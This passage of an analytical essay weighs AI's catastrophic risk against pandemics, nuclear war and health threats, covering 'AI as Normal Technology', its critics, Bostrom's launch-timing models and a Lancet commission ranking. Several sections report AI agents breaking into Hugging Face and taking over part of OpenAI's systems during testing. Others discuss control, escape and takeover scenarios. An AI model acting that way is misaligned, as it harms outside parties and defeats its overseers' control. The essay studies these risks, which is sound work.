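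An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people is 1% over ten years without AI and 3% with it. AI then raises expected deaths from 10 million to 30 million. Suppose also that pandemics in which attackers use AI account for 25 million of those 30 million deaths, because some attackers who could have managed without AI would use it anyway. Finally, suppose that AI causes 8 million expected deaths in ways that involve neither pathogens nor nuclear weapons, and that nuclear war causes 22 million.

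| Rule for assigning deaths (millions) | AI | Biology | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the weapon | 8 | 30 | 22 | 60 |
| To AI whenever an attacker used it | 33 | 5 | 22 | 60 |
| To AI only the increase it causes | 28 | 10 | 22 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 18 | 20 | 22 | 60 |
| Shared deaths counted twice | 33 | 30 | 22 | 85 |

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. AI contributes nothing to the pandemic toll if it is added before biology, because there is no pathogen to help with, and 20 million deaths if it is added after. Its share is the average of the two, 10 million.

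Each of the three threats ranks first under at least one of these rules, although the facts are the same in every row. The last row is a mistake because it counts the same 25 million deaths under both AI and biology. This puts biology well above nuclear war, even though most of the biological deaths are already counted under AI.

The best rule for deciding whether to restrict AI is to assign it only the increase in expected deaths it causes, since those deaths would disappear without it. But the same rule gives biology a different figure from the one in the table. Without the ability to engineer pathogens, all 30 million expected pandemic deaths would disappear, including the 20 million assigned to AI. Both figures are correct, and each is useful for a decision about that technology, but a ranking that treats them as separate deaths counts 20 million twice.

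The rule also depends on knowing what would happen in a world without AI, which nobody can observe. If the chance of an engineered pandemic without AI were 2.5% instead of 1%, the expected deaths from the pandemic risk AI adds would fall from 20 million to 5 million. AI's total would then be 13 million, below nuclear war at 22 million and biology at 25 million.

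## The case against uniqueness: AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their view most fully. They call AI normal but still expect it to transform the economy, over decades and with people in control throughout. If they are right that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", Coxon is wrong to worry about research more than deployment.

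### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers discover new methods, such as language models. Developers then build applications on those methods, and people gradually adopt the applications. Finally, organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. A better model can appear overnight, but the last stage took about 40 years for electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam power with electric power until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and reorganised their workers.

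AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

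Learning is also slower when mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but theirs took more than two decades because they could not let cars crash millions of times.

Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

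### Intelligence and power

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system far more intelligent than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the thing to measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today are born hardly cleverer than their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have given them vastly more power. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people who also have AI, and they doubt that AI alone would have a meaningful advantage.

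Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But for people to lose control, a capable system must also acquire power and then use it against them. Alignment researchers concentrate on the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first by giving each system only the access it needs for its task, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and building in automatic cut-offs. Engineers already use all of these methods.

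"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that luck and missing information limit performance in many fields, and that people are already close to the limit. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because RAND listed persuasion among the four abilities an AI would need to cause extinction.

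### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent most accidents because accidents are bad for business, with regulation where that incentive is not enough. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and is now ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media did not follow this pattern, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Autonomous agents could have the same problem. For example, when Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026, it did not know who was responsible.

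Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to manage arms races one industry at a time, as they did in meatpacking and aviation. They also doubt that countries will compete by neglecting safety, because a country that does so will suffer most of the accidents itself. They therefore compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for a faulty medical program but less so for an agent that can copy itself across borders. Their essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover the false report about the Chinese ship or any use of AI in nuclear command, and readers cannot take it as an assessment of AI's total danger.

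On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The paper therefore argues that training models to refuse dangerous requests will never be enough, and that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, secure software and controls on dangerous biological materials. It adds that AI's usefulness to terrorists does not make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as the internet's usefulness to them does not make it an internet risk. That goes too far, because if AI increases the risk of bioterrorism, the increase is an AI risk, wherever the best defence is.

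"AI as Normal Technology" treats misaligned AI as the least serious danger. The paper argues that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. It treats deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and predicts that better AI will help detect it.

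"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show this. The paper compares it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. It does not count nuclear war as speculative, because no measurement could settle whether it will happen.

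This distinction is a good reason to do more research into the risk, but it should not change AI's place in a ranking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI takeover is impossible, and a 50% chance that it has a 2% probability of killing everyone this decade. The overall probability is then 1%, which still puts AI above tobacco in expected deaths.

### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They would strengthen critical systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect such limits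 to become useless or increasingly harsh. Limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one stolen or faulty model could endanger everyone who relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended this position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimated that restricting the best models delays the wide availability of similar abilities by a few months at most. Governments could enforce nuclear controls because bombs require enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI has no similar physical bottleneck. But advanced chips are at least a partial bottleneck for training. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge.

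Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asked whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their argument about safety, which is a coherent position because the two are largely separate. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms therefore offers no protection against criminals who use AI, and the pair's case on misuse depends entirely on whether defenders can keep up.

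They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, and blame this on how badly ordinary policymaking works in the United States. Their plan depends on many agencies cooperating well, so it is vulnerable to the same weakness. More seriously, the 2025 essay concedes that some of their measures, such as encouraging the release of open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Resilience also works only if people survive the first disaster and can learn from it, so it suits the many harms that stop short of catastrophe but does much less about the catastrophe Coxon fears.

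### What this implies for the danger of research

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model in a laboratory harms few people until someone puts it to use. AI would then be more like nuclear weapons, whose danger comes mostly from finished arsenals, than like virology, where the research itself is hazardous. A pause in training would achieve little compared with better supervision of the hospitals, banks and armies that use AI.

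The most direct evidence against this comes from the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked outsiders while their developers were still testing them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may handle such incidents badly, and that similar ones could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the rules broadly.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company deploys an agent, in the relevant sense, whenever it gives the agent hacking tools and a route to real computers. That would preserve their principle, but it would also mean that some of the riskiest deployment happens inside AI laboratories, often before release.

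### The critics' replies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its members answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. In July 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions once it returned. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, usually without their hospitals having formally decided to adopt it.

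Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that figures for doctors' use of AI often include chores such as transcribing notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is also much safer than letting it make the decision. They make the stronger case about doctors, but their answer does not apply to the users that matter most to the AI Futures Project, which are the AI companies.

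AI companies are expert users of AI, with little regulation to slow them down and no cautious customers to persuade. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code without AI in 2021, were copying short pieces of code from chatbots by 2023, and had agents editing whole files by 2025 or 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, went further and said he now believed that AI research would be automated from end to end.

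The AI Futures Project also questions whether AI systems must learn slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may mostly reflect how inefficiently past AI systems learned from data. A system that learned as quickly as a person would need far fewer dangerous trials. This is a fair reply, but faster learning would not shorten a clinical trial, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

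The dispute over control is more fundamental. Email filters and access limits work against ordinary criminals, but they will not stop a determined national intelligence service. Such services check their own agents' loyalty as well as securing their computers, and the AI Futures Project sees alignment as the equivalent for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume people will not let AI systems act on their own in important matters until the systems have proved reliable. But if a system can acquire access that nobody gave it, their plan to keep power away from it depends on the security of every computer it can reach.

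Competition could also weaken oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. That is probably true of a system that fails every day, but a company could profit from an agent that fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, and a competitor that removed the human reviewer would be faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI finish larger tasks without human checks "an ever-present temptation", but they expect the added risk to discourage it.

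Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not imply that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Early adoption data cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect the early years to look fairly ordinary.

### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Their main dispute is therefore about whether and how soon developers can build it. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of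 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they think AI would first need long experience of the real world.

Both sides also said that alignment remains unsolved, that current AI must not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should examine models both during and after training. They agreed that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic". That agreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the speed of research hardly matters, because such an improvement would take place inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that the danger comes from the secrecy, which would stop outsiders from preparing.

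Their view of AI self-improvement changed over the following year. In September 2025 they had written that the field was "nowhere close" to it, although they admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that companies could achieve self-improvement in the lab, but argued that it would not automatically lead to humanlike AI, rapid economic change or superintelligence. He said a self-improving system might only become faster and more efficient, because those qualities are easy to measure. He added that a new drug would still need years of trials.

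In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list the prospects of AI self-improvement among the subjects society needs evidence about. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, and they want resilience to become central to managing its risks.

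### The record so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test because they avoid dated forecasts and once called it "almost tautological". But some predictions in the 2025 essay and the joint statement can be checked against evidence from 2026.

| Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI changes employment and the wider economy slowly | Held so far |
| AI spreads slowly in high-stakes civilian work | Mostly held |
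| Owners immediately shut down systems that break rules | Failed at OpenAI |
| AI cannot work alone for long periods before strong AGI | Failed, at least for hacking |
| AI does not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Doubtful, at least in mathematics |
| AI research speeds up, but not dramatically | Unclear |
| AI does not clearly beat trained people at political forecasting or harmful persuasion | Too early to judge |

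The essay's economic predictions have done best. In May 2026 American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. According to a comment at Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined yearly revenue of around $60 billion, which is very high for such a young technology but low compared with what the models seem able to do. Both facts fit the essay's distinction between buying a tool and reorganising work around it.

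Narayanan argues that the gap exists because AI agents have become much more capable but not much more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A business could use the first agent for the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the second did.

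This also affects what people should conclude from the length of tasks that AI can finish. METR's usual measure is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. A model can therefore reach an impressive task length while still failing far too often for a hospital. But unreliability protects people much less against attackers. If an agent succeeds at a break-in only 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is

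1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

An employer needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

The sceptics' case has weakened most on longer tasks. Narayanan reported in July that an agent had built an app and uploaded it to Apple's App Store, in a test his team designed to be closer to real work than a benchmark. The same month, OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face and moving through its systems with nobody directing them. This is hard to reconcile with the joint statement's prediction that AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's agents were not doing useful work, but that hardly matters when assessing danger.

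OpenAI's response also counts against the paperclip robot example, because a company with strong commercial reasons to be careful did not immediately shut down a system that broke the rules. Staff let a run continue after the June alert, and in July they restarted the tests within days of finding that agents had taken over part of the company's systems.

In his July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later makes that claim look too confident, but he had also said that AI does best where someone can check the answer, as with a proof. In August, two case studies suggested that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary in *At a glance*. Two cases are very few, and results about agents go out of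 date within months.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Whether that means AI research has sped up "dramatically" is a matter of interpretation. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the middle position that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff. A doubling is consistent with that view, and also with the early part of the much steeper curve that the AI Futures Project expects.

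Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore been most accurate about how slowly society changes and least accurate about how AI companies handle their own systems. Their best-supported argument is little help in judging whether AI research is dangerous, because that research happens in the organisations that adopt AI fastest.

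## The danger of not building AI: Bostrom's calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research is especially dangerous, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that it may be very dangerous and asks what would happen without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that one could therefore equally reverse the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during surgery but will die before long without it.

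The basic idea is much older. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good began a paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), Good probably feared that people would otherwise kill themselves off. Ordinary deaths are enough for Bostrom's argument, even without a catastrophe of that kind.

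### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. L0 is the average number of years that people alive today have left without it, L1 is the number they would have if it went well, and p is the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − p) × L1 is greater than L0, which means

p < 1 − L0/L1

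Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For L1, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, which makes the threshold 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

The arithmetic is correct, but Bostrom later said he had "picked somewhat arbitrarily" the figure of 1,400. Smaller gains lower the threshold a lot:

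| Average years left if the launch goes well | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 60 | 33.3% |
| 45 | 11.1% |
| 41 | 2.4% |

Even so, an average gain of about four and a half years would outweigh a 10% risk, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate. Bostrom has said that the 97% is only the level of risk below which average life expectancy rises, and that he doesn't call that level acceptable.

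Coxon's sentence could still be true, since an operation can be worth having and also be the most dangerous thing a patient ever does.

### When waiting makes the operation safer

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. The practical choice is therefore between building it now and building it later, and the 97% figure doesn't apply to that choice.

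Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share every year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it costs in deaths. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before a launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If t is negative, it is best to launch at once. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and t is 9.5 × ln(1.074), or about eight months.

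These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the figures found the slip.)

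If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. The threshold for launching immediately is also far below 97%, at about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.4% if it falls by half. But a 19% risk still means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of humanity. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a year's delay would mean less than a third as many deaths as the formula assumes. Putting the actual death rate into the same calculation lowers the 19% threshold to about 6%. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting nearly five years. The correction is rough, because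 the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it reverses the conclusion at Hubinger's figure.

By this calculation, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year of safety research would lower it that much, and that question matters far more than whether people could live for 1,400 years.

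The answer also depends on how people value their future. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay under the basic formula is zero. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, it drops back to zero. Bostrom adds that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this caution makes the best delays longer, but not drastically. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is still when it reaches about 21%.

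### Why Bostrom would hurry first and pause later

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a superintelligence exists, then slow down later. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its help.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. During a pause after the system is ready, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three to four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Five years of early research would cut the risk by 41%, while the first 1.3 years of the pause would cut it by 48%. If the risk today is 20% and people can control both stages, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip as much of the five years as possible and then pause for 1.3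 years.

If Bostrom is right, the danger lies in deployment, and research should go faster. But this follows largely from his model's assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system poses no risk while researchers are still studying it. The incidents of 2026 make that assumption hard to accept, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while researchers were testing them. Suppose a pause would cut the risk at launch from 20% to 10%. It would not improve our chance of survival if the system had about an 11% chance of escaping and killing everyone during the pause.

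Bostrom partly allows for this. He says a launch may be gradual, and he wants researchers to raise the system's abilities slowly while they look for faults. That would help if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for researchers to notice them. His model with safety tests is more flexible than a fixed date, because good results bring the launch forward and bad ones delay it. But the tests in that model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and Bostrom stresses that they are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

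Hurrying could also make the later pause harder to arrange. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months. If a race brought several companies to the same point at the same time, none of them would have much time to stop.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, adds that investors might lose interest, which would make progress hard to restart. One reader of Bostrom's paper replied that many of these are descriptions of failed pauses, not reasons to speed up. This objection is partly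 fair, but anyone proposing a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He therefore measures the loss from extinction only by the years of life that today's population would otherwise have left, and excludes later generations.

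Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, called a goal like this "deeply sociopathic". He pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on remote chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He also argued that governments act more like guardians of their present citizens than of all possible future people. Habryka answered that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades and centuries. Both descriptions of governments are plausible, since a government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether there are any.

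Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. Another reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, deaths from old age are no reason to build AI sooner. The danger in waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise. For example, if AI's risk is 10% and falls by a tenth in a year, waiting that year lowers it by one percentage point.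 Waiting is then worthwhile unless the other dangers add up to more than about 1% a year.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, even counting future people. Binder also found that it is rational for selfish actors to accept more risk, which is worrying if they decide.

### A gamble without consent

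Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision" and that his calculation only helps to inform it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy with surgery still fails in an important way. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, whereas the decision to build AI would apply to all eight billion people at once, so nobody could refuse it individually.

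Bostrom also says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Suppose that the risk falls by 10% a year, and that a woman of 80 has a 6% chance of dying in the coming year while a man of 30 has a 0.1% chance. By the reasoning behind Bostrom's formula, launching now is better for her than waiting if the risk is below about 36%, but better for him only if it is below about 0.3%. Any single launch date therefore imposes odds on some people that they would be right to refuse.

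Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over to answer the objection that people who have already had 70 years have less to gain. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The averages also don't show how the benefits are distributed. If only one person in ten received the new medicine, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 176, and a 77% risk would be acceptable under the simplest model. The other nine would face that risk without benefiting. Several readers added that the calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

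### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom's argument is weakest if people can get much of the benefit without superintelligence. One reader called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, because narrower AI could bring major benefits without being as autonomous. Coxon's proposal to prioritize medical discovery over raw gains in intelligence relies on a similar hope.

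Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In a scenario where the system already exists and its initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 for people who care more about the distant future. He models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine is. Another reader complained that this omission biases the main results towards launching too soon.

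He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and he adds in his paper that new treatments need long trials before they reach enough people to change death rates. He also thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he sees as another reason to pause late. It is at least as good a reason to direct AI research towards medicine now. It is uncertain how far that could go, because the AI systems best at medical research may be the same general ones that people fear.

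## The Lancet Commission's ranking of 17 threats

Bostrom weighs the danger of AI against disease and old age, which kill far more people at present. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* put all of these on one list and estimated how much healthy life people could lose to each by 2100. The commissioners thought that only two of their 17 threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction this century, and they considered extinction unlikely in both cases. They estimated that obesity could cause a greater loss of healthy life than either.

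The commission's 35 experts worked for about three years. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chaired it with Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They presented the results in Berlin on 11 October, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?*

AI was not on the commission's initial list of threats. When IHME (2022) announced the commission, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, and left room for others. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* (Lay, 2026) reports Murray as saying that the commissioners began by thinking there were three big threats (conflict, climate and pandemics). *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from the American think tank CSIS, still described malicious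 AI as a "wildcard" when the commission was planning to publish in February.

### How the commissioners measured harm

They counted in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to illness:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with illness × severity)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies 40 years early accounts for 40 DALYs, and someone who spends 20 years with an illness of severity 0.2 accounts for 4. A child's death therefore adds more DALYs than an old person's, though a simple count of deaths would treat them the same. Illnesses that rarely kill also count, which is partly why poor mental health is on the list.

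To qualify, a threat had to cause at least a billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, about twice the toll of Covid-19, and be something that policy could change. Kanem called this definition "deliberately inclusive", and it explains why low educational attainment appears on the same list as nuclear war.

For each threat, the commissioners modelled a best and a worst plausible future. They called the difference the "amenable" loss, meaning the part that policy could still prevent. For example, holding global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would avert 1.89 billion DALYs.

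The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because both are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe before 2100. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, they left out mirror life because nobody has made it and they thought it was too early to put a number on the danger. That reason is sensible, but it applies almost as well to AI, since nobody has built an AI system that could kill everyone. The commissioners may have included AI because forecasters had already put numbers on its danger.

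### AI beside obesity, smoking and climate change

Press reports put the loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion DALYs, and the loss from nuclear conflict at 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths.

| Threat | DALYs, 2025 to 2100 | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | Gap between best and worst futures |
| Malicious AI | about 10.4 billion | Apparently an average weighted by probability |
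| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | Apparently an average weighted by probability |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | Gap between best and worst futures |
| Smoking | over 1 billion | Minimum for inclusion |
| Natural pandemics | over 1 billion | Minimum for inclusion |

If these figures are right, malicious AI does less than half as much harm as obesity and more than five times as much as climate change. The harm from obesity is equivalent to another Covid-19 pandemic about every 20 months for the rest of the century.

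But the figures in the ranking do not all measure the same thing. Obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs is the gap between its best and worst outcomes. AI's 10.4 billion can't be, because in AI's worst outcome everybody dies, which alone would amount to hundreds of billions of DALYs. The AI figure only makes sense as the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability. The ranking therefore compares the part of a near-certain loss that policy could prevent with the expected loss from an uncertain disaster.

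The size of the smoking threat is also unclear from its entry, because "over 1 billion" is only the threshold. The World Health Organization puts tobacco deaths at 7 million a year. At that rate, 525 million people would die in 75 years. If each lost 20 years of healthy life, the total would be 10.5 billion DALYs, almost exactly the figure for malicious AI. This rough calculation covers the whole toll, not just the avoidable part, and smoking may well decline, but it suggests that tobacco and AI are much closer than they appear in the table.

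The nuclear figures work out at about 70 DALYs per death, which is high because the average person alive has only about 40 years left. Statisticians usually measure early death against an ideal lifespan longer than most people's, and the survivors of a nuclear war would also suffer a lot of illness. Tobacco at its present rate would kill four times as many people as the commission expects nuclear war to kill, but the two would cause about the same loss of healthy years.

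The average of 133 million deaths also covers outcomes ranging from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors, according to Cribb (2026) in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*. In the famine models, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5.7 billion people, so a 2.3% chance of that war by 2100, or about 0.03% a year, would produce an average of 133 million deaths. The commissioners must therefore think such a war is very unlikely, or that most nuclear wars would be much smaller. For comparison, they expect 81 million deaths from conventional wars over the same period.

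RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, but the commission says it could do so through famine. The commission cites superforecasters who share its view, as well as 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The accidents and close calls are good evidence that a war could start by mistake, but they are irrelevant to whether anyone would survive it.

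### The forecasts behind the AI figure

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from past cases, so the commission relied on expert opinion and on superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in the past. Anderson traces the numbers to a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. Cribb reports a collective figure of 10%, which matches neither group's estimate and may refer to something short of extinction.

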